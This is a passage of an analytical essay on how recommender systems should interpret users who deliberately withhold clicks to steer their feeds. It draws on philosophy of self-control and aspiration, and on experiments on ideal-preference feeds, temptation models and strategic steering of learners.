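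Cowen also sees no reason to favor the rule-oriented self by default. He makes an exception for cases such as alcohol and hard drugs, but thinks that people who constantly thwart their impulses become frustrated and rigid. He cites Immanuel Kant as a warning. Kant regulated his meals, walks and bedtime to the minute and ordered his servant to wake him at five, however much Kant pleaded. Cowen credits impulsive selves with much of the fun we have, and suggests that advertising may do consumers good by breaking down their discipline.

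A video service paid by the minute would no doubt welcome the argument that people can be too self-disciplined. But as Schelling points out, bystanders have their own stakes in other people's self-control, and an operator that earns more from gossip is a poor judge of whether Ana is being too hard on herself. Cowen also concedes that while it might be best for an overdisciplined person to want less discipline, succeeding may be better for them than failing, given that they do want it. If the service counteracts Ana's steering, she will still want restraint but won't get it.

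Another answer to both economists is that the reflective wish can take priority without always prevailing. The feed Ana steers towards is still 25% gossip. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, a 2014 paper on divided judgement, describes how a person can hold two best judgements at once, one more comprehensive than the other, and act akratically by following the less comprehensive one. "Gossip is fun, and a quarter of my feed is enough" is more comprehensive than "This clip would be fun" because it includes that judgement and adds to it. By this standard, Ana's reflective wish deserves priority only if it takes the fun into account. If she declares gossip worthless on reflection, having laughed at it the night before, her reflective judgement leaves out that enjoyment, and Cowen's complaint is justified.

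### Whether there is a true preference to recover

So far, everyone has assumed that Ana's reflective wish is reasonably definite. Behavioural economists often go further and assume that a person who chooses inconsistently still has consistent underlying preferences, which one can reconstruct by removing the effects of inattention, poor information and weak self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to think such a chooser exists.

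People's choices can be obviously inconsistent without showing which one is the mistake. In one experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while others, choosing between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. In another, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later, and more of them picked unhealthy options if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The time of day when they chose is a bad reason to prefer a Mars bar to an apple next week, but that doesn't tell us which snack is the right choice.

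Better reasoning may not settle whether the reflective wish should outrank the impulse. Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They then give him the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. This SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do. Unless some formula converts pleasure and health into a single scale, he may still find that neither option is better overall. If so, he makes no error by taking the more prominent one, as Joe does. Joe's choices could therefore depend on the display even if he has no hidden preference for it to distort.

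The cafeteria argument also applies to a home screen, where the operator arranges the options and watches what people choose more closely than a cafeteria manager would. There may be no fact about whether Ana "really" wants 20%, 25% or 35% gossip. But the argument is an equal problem for discounting, because Ana's naive click rate of 80% depends on which clips the service put at the top and how it presented them. An operator who recovers that rate has not uncovered her true taste either.

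The case for the reflective wish can survive this objection because it requires only a comparison Ana actually makes, that 67% is too much, and not a complete ranking hidden inside her. That judgment is a real attitude of hers, though it conflicts with another. Infante and colleagues allow that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. They also accept that an analyst may, for convenience, impose a consistent model on inconsistent choices, provided nobody presents the result as what the person secretly wanted. A service has to pick some number, and it can pick 25% on the same terms, without claiming that Ana secretly wanted exactly that.

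Infante and colleagues would prefer a standard that respects people's choices without asking what preferences lie behind them. That standard helps Ana here, because she chose to click on 20% of gossip clips. She would click on 80% if she gave no thought to what the service learns, but she never made that choice, so it would be odd to speak of respecting it. Sugden has defended such a standard elsewhere, partly on the ground that people seldom acknowledge self-control problems. Lever, in a master's thesis on Sugden's work, finds this claim poorly supported because Sugden looks only at how many people adopt devices for constraining themselves. People can have self-control problems and still dislike such devices. Some Chinese app users, for example, turned personalisation off to escape a compulsive feed, then turned it back on when the feed became dull.

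### Tastes a person is trying to acquire

Ana already enjoys documentaries. Suppose she also plays opera recordings, which bore her, because she would like to become someone who loves opera. She rarely opens one on impulse and usually gives up within ten minutes. Neither her clicks nor her enjoyment suggests a preference for opera, and it isn't clear that she values it yet.

Frankfurt's framework does not fit Ana's case well. He says that nobody can want a desire to be their will unless they already have that desire. He does discuss a doctor who wants a desire he lacks, a craving for a drug, so that he can understand how it feels and help his patients. But the doctor hopes never to act on the craving, while Ana hopes to end up listening to opera for its own sake. Watson's account fits her better, since he observes that people often form values about things they have never desired. Yet he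 also says that someone who lacks the appetite for food could not fully understand the value of dining. Ana is in much the same position with opera, and can't properly explain in a cool moment what is good about it.

The philosopher Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people in this position. Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition. An ambitious person pursues something whose value they already grasp, such as money or status, while an aspirant is trying to learn to see a value they grasp only dimly. Her example is a student in a music appreciation class who promises herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. The chocolate can't be her whole reason, since any class with chocolate would then do, and love of the music can't be her reason yet. Callard says she acts on a "proleptic" reason, one part of which can move her now, while she expects to understand the other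 part better later. The student knows that her present reasons are inadequate, which is part of what makes her an aspirant.

If Callard is right, the learner's usual targets are all wrong for Ana's opera listening. Next week's clicks and this week's boredom reflect the taste she is trying to leave behind. Better data wouldn't reveal her endorsed value, because it is still forming. A service that stops recommending opera after she is bored for ten minutes may be right that she didn't enjoy it that evening, but fail to account for her effort to learn to like it.

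Almost any failure to enjoy something can be mistaken for aspiration. Ana may only want to impress a colleague, which in Callard's terms is ambition. Or she may have tried opera for a year and learned that she doesn't like it. If she returned to opera after being bored, looked for easier ways into it, or began to prefer one recording to another, that would be some evidence of aspiration, though not decisive.

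The later Ana's approval is not enough to decide the matter, because the operator helps produce the values behind it. A year of gossip might leave her glad of the gossip, and if later approval were enough, a service could justify any change in people that it was able to bring about. Callard does hold that the values an aspirant eventually acquires help make sense of the earlier effort, but the opera project is different from the gossip because Ana started it and does the work. A recommender can support an aspiration she has begun, but Callard's account does not justify choosing one for her.

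### Steering as a decision about one's own surroundings

A simpler argument for following Ana's steering doesn't depend on which of her selves is authentic. People are normally entitled to arrange their own surroundings. Schelling lists things they keep out of the house, including liquor, televisions and car keys. A grocer who noticed that a customer had stopped buying biscuits wouldn't slip some into the bag just because the customer still craved them. Withholding a click is a way of arranging one's feed, and an operator that discounts Ana's steering replaces her decision about her own screen with its own view of which behaviour counts.

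This argument from autonomy covers more people than the argument from endorsement. It applies to Ben, who has no inner conflict, and to an Ana who decides after all that she would like more gossip. It doesn't require a settled judgement or a complete set of preferences. Only the person's decision matters, together with the fact that it mainly concerns them. (Where it changes what other people receive, the argument needs more support.)

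Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch define autonomy as the control a person has over their own evaluations and choices, and worry that nudges diminish it by exploiting psychological quirks. Infante and colleagues reply that this brings back the inner rational chooser, since no real person chooses free of psychological influence. The argument about surroundings does not depend on that ideal, because Ana may be as susceptible to layout and mood as everyone else and still have a better claim than the operator to decide what is on her screen.

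Mistaken beliefs about the algorithm cause the most trouble. Suppose that Ben would like 40% gossip but, fearing a flood of it, holds back his clicks and gets 25%. Clicking freely would give him 67%. He could get the 40% he wants by clicking on 40% of gossip clips and still clicking on 60% of documentaries, since 40/(40 + 60) is 40%. The recommender gives him too little gossip if it follows his clicks and too much if it discounts his restraint. Like the electricity customer with the confusing tariffs, he has made a decision about his surroundings while misunderstanding how the controls work.

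In such a case, respecting Ben's decision means respecting what he was trying to achieve. If the operator knows his goal, it could silently correct the result, but usually it will be guessing. Explaining how clicks affect the feed is better, because Ben can then correct the mistake himself and the operator needn't know his goal. It would be worse to discount users' choices merely because they might be mistaken. Most users have only a rough idea of how ranking works, so an operator could override nearly all of them on that basis, relying on ignorance it could have reduced.

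Social pressure raises a different problem, since Carla's restraint may come more from her family than from her. If her relatives would merely tease her, she has made an ordinary compromise about a shared living room, and the operator should not undo it. If a partner inspects the screen and punishes her for what is on it, her clicks are very poor evidence of what she wants to watch. The operator should still follow them, because discounting them would put gossip on the screen the partner inspects. The less free her decision was, the more harm an operator could do by overriding it where others can see. She lacks a private place to watch, and the operator can offer one without inferring anything about her tastes.

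After six months of documentaries, Ana may regret her choice and complain that she has become dull and that the service should have known better. Schelling's doubts about Ahab's thanks apply equally to her complaint, because she makes it when she no longer faces 67% gossip every evening. Her regret is a good reason for her to decide differently now, but it doesn't show that the operator should have overruled her earlier, unless the operator knew something relevant and kept it from her.

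Regret matters more when a decision is hard to undo. Schelling notes that legal systems guard against impetuous acts mainly by imposing delays. A choice about a feed ought to need less protection than a marriage because it is easier to reverse, but only if the learner lets the user reverse it. At 25% gossip, Ana still sees enough clips to change her mind by clicking on them. If a teaching-aware system treated her refusals as teaching and removed all gossip, she would have no gossip clips to click, and her first decision would accidentally become permanent. An operator who follows steering out of respect for autonomy should therefore keep some of the refused material in view, or at least easy to find.

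### What a designer should do for Ana, Ben and Carla

The positions disagree about theory more than about Ana's feed. The table assumes that the designer knows each person's motive.

| If the designer accepts that | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm judgement has authority over impulse | keep gossip near 25% | give him the mix he endorses, probably with more gossip | find out what she values apart from her family's opinion |
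| impulses sometimes reflect better reasons | keep gossip near 25% but easy to reach, and check again later | no conflict to settle | give weight to what she watches in private |
| neither self should win every time | make sure some gossip remains | no conflict to settle | no conflict to settle, unless she disapproves of gossip herself |
| there may be no true preference to recover | treat 25% as a workable setting | treat his mix as a workable setting | allow different settings for shared and private screens |
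| she is trying to acquire a taste | keep offering opera despite her boredom, while she keeps trying | does not apply | does not apply |
| people may arrange their own surroundings | follow her clicks and leave a way back | explain the rule and let him choose again | keep gossip off the shared screen and offer a private one |

None of the recommendations in the table is to restore Ana's 67%. To justify restoring it, an operator would have to show that her judgement was mistaken and that the operator was entitled to correct the mistake without asking her. Arpaly's argument could help show the first, but none of the writers discussed here gives an argument for the second. Whether people in Ana's position are happier with the feed they steer towards is a separate empirical question, and bad enough results could change the recommendations.

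An operator who doesn't know the motives can act more easily on the argument from autonomy. The argument from endorsement requires knowing why each of the three withholds clicks, which the operator can't learn from their records. Under the argument from autonomy, the operator can start by giving all three the 25% that their clicks produce, explaining how the feed works and providing a private screen. Ana then has roughly what she wanted, Ben has too little gossip until he reads the explanation, and Carla has a home screen that her family can look at.

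## Testing whether people are better off with the feed they aspire to

Respect for Ana's choice can justify giving her a feed with 25% gossip, but it doesn't show that she will be happy with it. She might enjoy her evenings less, save documentaries she never opens, or switch to another service. An *aspirational feed* selects content that matches what a person wishes they consumed, rather than what they tend to click. A large experiment has tested such recommendations, but it gave each participant only one article.

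### The ideal-preferences experiment

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) began with a training study of 898 people. Each person saw 52 posts of news articles and rated how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. They also rated how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models to predict a person's "actual" and "ideal" ratings of ten articles from their answers about the other 42. The models were only moderately accurate. The article a model ranked first was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by guessing.

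In the main experiment, 6,488 new people responded to the same 42 posts. The researchers then recommended one of the other ten articles to each person. One group got the article that the model predicted they would want most, another got the one they would ideally want most, and a third got a random one. Participants rated the recommendation and chose between reading it and reading an article picked at random from the ten. Everybody then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random ones on every measure.

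To compare the two kinds of recommendation, the researchers used only the 2,504 people for whom the models picked different articles. If the three groups were about equal in size, that is slightly under 60% of the people in the two personalised groups. For the rest, the models' picks did not differ, even though the researchers had chosen the ten articles for how much people's actual and ideal preferences differed on them.

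The table shows the results for those 2,504 people. Scores are on a seven-point scale, except for clicks and willingness to pay. The last column is converted from the reported t-values, assuming two equal-sized groups.

| Measure | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% | – |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
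| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 | +0.25 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |

So people enjoyed the ideal-preference article less but felt better off for having read it. These effects are small to moderate by the usual standards of psychology, and the ones that matter most to a company's income are the smallest.

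The gain in feeling better off is limited evidence of a real benefit, because the question is so close to the one used to choose the article. The ideal model tended to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while the actual model leaned towards a paternity scandal. Somebody who says she would ideally read personal finance tips will probably also say that reading them did her good, even if she never acts on them. Both answers come from reflection. Enjoyment depends more on impulse, and the ideal model did worse on that measure.

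Requiring people to read the articles let the researchers compare them fairly, because otherwise only keen readers would have rated them. But on a real service, people benefit only from the articles they open. If the bottom of the scale means no benefit and an unopened article has none, then the ideal article's benefit, as measured by feeling better off, is 40% of 2.91, or 1.16, and the actual article's is 52% of 2.20, or 1.14. On time well spent, the ideal article scores lower, at 1.30 compared with 1.49. This arithmetic is crude, since the scale was never meant to have a true zero and people who skip an article do something else instead, but it shows that a fall in clicks from 52% to 40% can cancel most of the benefit of showing the ideal article.

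The ideal articles were also only slightly less appealing. When the researchers simulated the recommendations on their training data, the ideal article scored 15 points higher than the alternative on ideal preference and only 4 points lower on actual preference, both on a 100-point scale. Ana's actual and ideal preferences conflict more than this, because on impulse she opens gossip twice as often as documentaries.

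A single session can't show whether people would actually return to such a service, only whether they say they would. It also can't show whether they would tire of worthy articles after a month or come to like them. One result faintly suggests that they might come to like them. Among people who would not have chosen the recommended article, those who had to read the ideal one said they were more likely, by 0.27 points, to read similar articles in future. The researchers had not predicted this, and the difference between choosers and non-choosers was only borderline significant.

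The experiment also didn't involve steering. The models learned what people ideally want from other people's answers to direct questions, so the results support targeting ideal preferences where an operator knows them, but don't show that an operator can infer those preferences from the clicks people withhold.

### Worthy films that wait

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) provides evidence of what people do when nobody makes them read or watch anything. It analysed the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers listed the films they wanted in a queue, kept up to three at home at a time, and paid no late fees, so they chose films in advance but decided what to watch on the evening itself. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006.

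To measure how worthy each film was, the researchers had 145 volunteers rate films as something one "should" watch and as something one "wants" to watch, then subtracted the second rating from the first. They used the 500 films that were also in the Quickflix catalogue to work out how the score depended on genre, age and so on, and estimated it for all 17,258 films. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in New Guinea, scored highest.

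Customers did keep the worthier films longer, by 2% for a film one standard deviation higher on the scale. The researchers estimate that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* 17% longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, or about a day and a half.

They also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film before the first 13.3% of the time when the first was the worthier of the two, and 11.3% otherwise. Analyzed separately, 55% of customers kept worthy films longer, so a large minority showed the opposite pattern.

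Milkman and colleagues attribute the delay to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is pleasant now. Another explanation is that people sensibly keep a serious film at home for the rare evening when they are in the mood for it. The researchers argued against this because the delay shrank as customers gained experience, and people wouldn't unlearn a sensible habit. But experienced customers may have got better at picking serious films they would soon want to watch. In a separate survey of 121 people who had returned such a pair out of order, 64.5% said the other film had been more appealing at the time, and 31.4% said they were saving the serious one for the right mood. Each explanation probably holds for some people.

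None of this shows that the customers were wrong to order documentaries. The records don't show whether they enjoyed the discs they returned, or even watched them. People may well be good judges of what they would like if they watched it. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that on MovieLens, a film-rating site, members' guesses about a particular film predicted their later rating better than all the recommender's signals combined, although the most confident members were somewhat too optimistic. Ana could be right that she will like a documentary and still put off starting it.

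Compared with the news experiment, the Quickflix study suggests that an aspirational feed loses some of its benefit between choosing and watching. The loss was small in that study, but customers had only three films at home to choose from. On a video service, viewers can always swipe to something more tempting, so the loss could be much larger.

### Longer trials of recent years

In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) automated what Ana does by hand. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts asks people, as they scroll, what they want to see more or less of. If fewer than 6% of the videos from the previous 48 hours match something a person asked for, the extension plays and likes matching videos in a background tab to train YouTube's recommender. If that isn't enough, it inserts them directly into the feed.

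Fifteen people took part over ten days, each in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight had the full system. The other seven could state preferences on a separate page, but had to press a button whenever they wanted the feed realigned. Videos that people had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of the feed with the full system and 20.3% without it. The full-system group also rated their time as better spent, but the difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with groups this small. Since both groups had a tool for shaping the feed, the trial doesn't compare an aspirational feed with an ordinary one.

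It does provide evidence about effort. People in the second group pressed the realignment button less than twice on average, despite having worse feeds, and one forgot that the system existed. Someone who steers by hand may also lapse, and the operator shouldn't take that to mean they have changed their mind.

A commercial test suggests that the loss of clicks in the news experiment isn't inevitable. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a seven-day trial on 5.1% of a short-video platform's main traffic. Training the recommender on users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires raised satisfaction, retention and watch time. But the trial targeted satisfaction rather than the feed people aspire to, and a person can be quite satisfied with a gossip clip they would ideally have skipped.

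The longest trial ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives, delivered through a browser extension. The alternatives promoted content such as constructive posts, credible news and posts that appeal to both parties. Political hostility fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. Well-being did not change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team suggests that it hadn't tested the rankings enough with users, or that news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

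These rankings followed the researchers' ideals, so a participant who wanted more gardening content didn't get it. The null result on well-being is therefore weak evidence about feeds built on people's own wishes. It is still a useful warning that content thoughtful people judge to be better won't necessarily make anyone feel better over six months.

In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) report a large field experiment on Facebook that prompted people to actively choose which news outlets to follow. The outlets people followed moved closer to their stated preferences, and the reduction in partisan slant persisted. This shows that people will act on a considered choice if someone makes it easy, but not that they are happier afterwards.

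The obvious missing trial would compare feeds built from people's own ideals with an ordinary feed over a period of months. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), which has people describe the feed they want, leaves the long-term effects to future work. In *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, Solheim and Wang (2026) registered a laboratory experiment in which they will ask people what content they want and measure effects on their well-being. In their earlier field experiment, algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who had shown an interest in body positivity, which was close to the opposite of what those users had signaled they wanted.

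### Stated preferences on Twitter

So far the evidence favours asking people what they want, though they may not then watch it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues raise a different worry, that people may ask for things that flatter them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

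Overall, people rated the engagement-based tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. If clicks and considered wishes conflicted on every subject, the engagement-based tweets should have been rated lower. For political tweets they were, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier than the chronological ones, and they made readers angrier. An operator therefore has more reason to look for a gap between clicks and wishes in some subjects, such as gossip in Ana's case, than in others.

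The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of twenty or so, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political camps than the engagement timeline. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

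Some of this may be due to the small pool of tweets. About half came from the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the timeline no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side. The researchers assembled the third timeline at a single moment, from ratings they already had. Nobody used it, so the study can't show how people would feel after a month of it.

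This hardly matters for Ana, who wants fewer celebrities, but it does matter for someone who steers their feed away from political opponents. That person's wish may be sincere, and granting it may improve their evenings while leaving them with a less accurate picture of half the country. A test that measures only whether users are pleased with the feed would miss this harm.

### Why time on the service is a poor test

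In the two-self model by Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions can mean a happier user or a less happy one. The model is simple enough to work through with numbers.

A person watches items one after another. Each is worth v on average to the reflective self, until that self has had enough, after which further items are worth nothing to it. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Every item also uses up time worth W elsewhere. So far the person would watch 1/(1 − q) items on average and then leave. But with probability p, an item grabs the impulsive self and keeps the person watching, so once the reflective self has had enough, they can leave only after an item that doesn't. This adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average. The expected net value of a visit is therefore

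v/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)]

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the person wants five items on average.

| Chance that an item grabs the impulsive self (p) | Average items watched | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 14, if the person visits | −4 |

As the content gets more gripping, sessions lengthen from five items to nine. At 0.9, the reflective self can foresee that a visit will leave the person worse off, and the person stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". An operator who judged the feed by session length would get no warning, because sessions keep getting longer until the person leaves.

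Longer sessions can also be a sign that the person is better off. If p stays at 0.5 and q rises to 0.875, the person wants eight items instead of five. The average session is again nine items, but the visit is now worth 7 instead of 1.

### What to recommend to someone who gives in

Knowing what a person values isn't enough to choose a good recommendation. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes one author's first order from Netflix's old DVD service, the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*. The author returned the disc unwatched four months later and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

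In their model, every item has a value for the person, called enrichment, and a temptation, which is its pull in the moment. The *choice score* is a weighted average of the two, and the person always picks the option with the highest choice score. One option is always the *outside option*, which is anything else the person could be doing, such as using another app or sleeping. Ratings depend on a *feedback score*, which averages the same two quantities but gives more weight to value, on the assumption that people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

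Suppose that Ana's choices give value a weight of 0.4 and temptation a weight of 0.6.

| Option | Value | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 1 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2 |
| Middling item, such as a lively science show | 6 | 7 | 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.6 |
| Outside distraction | 2 | 8 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6 |

The documentary is the most valuable recommendation, but if the service offers only that, Ana picks the distraction and gets a value of 2. If it offers the science show, she watches it and gets 6.

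Longer lists can also do harm. If a gossip clip with a value of 3 and a temptation of 10 is added, its choice score is 7.2, so Ana picks it over the science show and the value she gets falls from 6 to 3. In an ordinary model of choice, an extra recommendation can't hurt anyone, since people can ignore it.

The answer also depends on what Ana would otherwise be doing. Suppose the alternative is going to bed, which has a value of 8 and a temptation of 2, and so a choice score of 4.4. She would still stay up for the science show and get a value of 6, but she would turn down the documentary, go to bed and get 8, which makes the documentary the better recommendation for her.

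Usually the service doesn't know which outside option she has. Suppose it is the distraction with probability r, and otherwise she would go to bed. Offering the documentary gives an expected value of 2r + 8(1 − r), and offering the science show always gives 6. The science show is better if r is more than one third.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, to do best over many rounds, a service should recommend the item with the highest expected value in each round, counting the value of the outside option if the person turns the item down. The proof assumes that the service knows everything except which outside option is available at the moment. They call this policy "locally greedy" because it never sacrifices the present round for a later one.

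The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. A list is equivalent to its most tempting item, the one with the highest choice score, since that is what the person will pick. Any strategy therefore amounts to showing one item at a time, with each choice depending on which earlier items the person accepted. If the greedy rule is best for some number of rounds, the best strategy for one more round must be greedy after its first step. If its first item isn't the greedy choice, the service can move that item to its place later in the greedy order, or replace it with one of higher expected value, without losing anything.

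Real services have to estimate all this. The method fits value, temptation and each person's weights jointly to ratings and clicks, and uses the gap between ratings and clicks to separate value from temptation. It assumes that the service can tell when a person has left for an outside option, that the choice scores of these options follow a bell curve, and that a brief survey can measure their average value.

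In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, the method beat recommenders based on value alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks, even when it had to estimate everything. When the outside options were worse than the service's own content, the click-based recommender did better than the ratings-based one, but only because it kept people away from those options. This gives operators a reason not to assume that less tempting content is always better for people.

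The authors also tested the method with 32 million film ratings from MovieLens. The data don't record what the site recommended or what people declined, so the authors simulated the clicks, treating ratings of films outside their sample as outside options. They assumed that the ratings were free of temptation, estimated everybody's temptations from the simulated clicks, and treated the estimates as the truth about the users. Their recommender then beat the ratings-based and click-based ones over 50 simulated rounds. Because the simulated users were built to follow the model, the test shows that the method works if people behave as the model says. It doesn't show whether real people behave that way, and people who steer what the recommender learns about them do not.

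### How steering misleads the estimator

In the model, a person picks the option with the highest choice score without considering what the recommender will learn. This is reasonable under the theorem's conditions, because the service already has complete information about the person and steering would achieve nothing. Once the service has to learn from clicks, people have a reason to steer, but the estimator still assumes that nobody does. What follows is an inference from the model's equations, which Anwar and colleagues don't report testing.

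On a good evening, Ana opens the documentary instead of the distraction because she wants more documentaries in future. With the values and temptations given above, a naive person would make that choice only if their weight on value were at least 0.5. The estimator therefore raises its estimate of Ana's weight from 0.4 to at least 0.5, which implies that she can resist distractions. It starts to offer her documentaries on their own. The first time she is too tired to steer, she chooses the distraction and gets a value of 2, when the science show would have given her 6.

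Her withheld clicks have a similar effect. The gossip clip has more value and more temptation than the distraction, so no choice of weights can explain her skipping the clip for the distraction. If the estimator holds her weight at 0.4 and the clip's value at 3, it has to lower its estimate of the clip's temptation from 10 to below 7.4. It then predicts that she will prefer the science show to the clip, so listing both appears harmless. On a tired evening she will pick the clip and get a value of 3 instead of 6.

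Both mistakes make Ana look more strong-willed than she is. The predictions will be right while she keeps steering, so the mistakes only hurt her when she stops, which is when she most needs the help the method is supposed to give. With real data, the estimator could also make other mistakes, such as concluding that Ana has unusually attractive outside options. Ratings aren't a reliable reference point either, because people also use them to steer, like the listener who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated. An operator could try to remove steering from the data before fitting the model, but that has its own difficulties.

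### Signs that an aspirational feed is failing

An operator who follows Ana's steering should look for evidence that it isn't working. Three signs are fairly easy to collect, but each can be misleading.

Saved items left unopened are the most direct sign that a feed is too demanding for someone. Based on the Quickflix analysis, a service could measure this by comparing how long the same person leaves worthy and less worthy items unopened, and how often they open them in a different order from the one they chose. A difference of two percentage points is detectable across thousands of customers but not for Ana alone. A long list of unopened documentaries may also just mean that she likes having a choice. If she keeps saving documentaries but takes longer and longer to open them, the service could mix in things like the science show before treating this as evidence that she never cared for documentaries.

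Departures are harder to interpret, because people may leave a feed that is dull or one that grips them too well, as in the cold-turkey case. Their earlier usage should help distinguish the two. The two-self model predicts that sessions lengthen before someone quits a gripping feed, whereas boredom would more likely show up as shorter and rarer visits. Less use can also be a good thing. *Bonsai* (2025) notes that Meta's 2020 experiments with partly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and that people in other studies reported better well-being after leaving social media altogether. If Ana watches less because she goes to bed earlier, the feed has succeeded by the standard of Anwar and colleagues, but researchers would have to ask her what she does instead to find that out.

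Regret in later surveys comes closest to what the operator wants to know, but the answers depend on when people are asked. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports that in the short run people feel more regret about things they did, while regret about things they didn't do builds up over the years. Ana will therefore tend to regret the gossip she watched if she is surveyed the next morning, and the opera she never tried or the fun she denied herself if she is surveyed a year later. The same paper notes that people often regret passive scrolling and rarely regret messaging friends, so a service should ask about particular sessions instead of the app as a whole.

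Surveys should also measure enjoyment separately from whether use serves a person's goals. *SwitchTube* (2026), a study of an app that lets people switch between a search-centred version of YouTube and one full of recommendations, sets out separate hypotheses for short-term satisfaction and for how well use fits a person's goals. In the news experiment, people enjoyed the ideal recommendations less but felt better off, so asking about only one of these would have given a misleading picture. Researchers also have to survey people who have left the service, because those who remain are likely to be the ones the feed suits.

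## Choosing how to read one person who shares the system's goal

An operator who has decided to give Ana the feed she wants must still choose how the learner should interpret her clicks. The easiest case is a common-payoff game, where the service is scored entirely by how well her feed suits her and her clicks affect nobody else. When she skips a clip she would have enjoyed, the service may underestimate how much gossip tempts her, but she has no reason to cause that error unless it leads to a better feed, which is also what the service is for. Deceit normally benefits one party by harming another, but steering harms nobody here and is a way of teaching the service.

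### False answers that help

Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, tested whether people can help a program by giving it false information. The program had to find the highest point of a hidden curve by repeatedly choosing a position and asking how high the curve was there. The participant could see the whole curve and give any answer. After each answer, the program updated its estimate of the curve's height at each position and its uncertainty about that estimate, then asked about the position where their sum was highest. The program was a literal learner, meaning that it treated every answer as true.

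In the paper's illustration, true answers to the first three questions lead the program to concentrate on a minor peak. If the participant exaggerates the third answer, the program explores an area to the left where it has little information. A well-chosen false answer can therefore direct the program to a better part of the curve, when a true one would only give it information about a single point. Ana has a similar problem, because she can open or skip a clip but can't ask for a quarter of her clips to be gossip.

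Each of the 21 participants played ten rounds of ten questions and then twenty rounds of five. Their score was the highest point found so far on the true curve, so exaggerating couldn't raise it directly. They scored higher than the same program did with true answers (p < 0.001), and their scores rose faster (p = 0.031). Two participants did worse than the program alone. One had not understood the task, and the other had answered at random in some rounds to see what would happen.

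Answers differed from the truth by an average of 19.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation was 26, so there were probably many small distortions and a few very large ones. Moderate distortion appeared to work best, but the evidence is weak because participants chose how much to distort and may have distorted more on difficult curves.

Most participants had a technical background, and the screen showed them the program's current estimate and its uncertainty. In a small pilot without this display, people were much less able to steer. Video services don't normally show users such a display.

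### Four pairings of person and learner

Colella and colleagues did not test a program that expected false answers. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a learner should expect people to teach, given that it may be wrong about them. They define two kinds of person and two kinds of learner:

- A naive person pursues the goal directly, without considering what the learner will infer.
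- A literal learner assumes that the person is naive, and responds as well as possible on that assumption.
- A teaching person acts so as to inform a literal learner.
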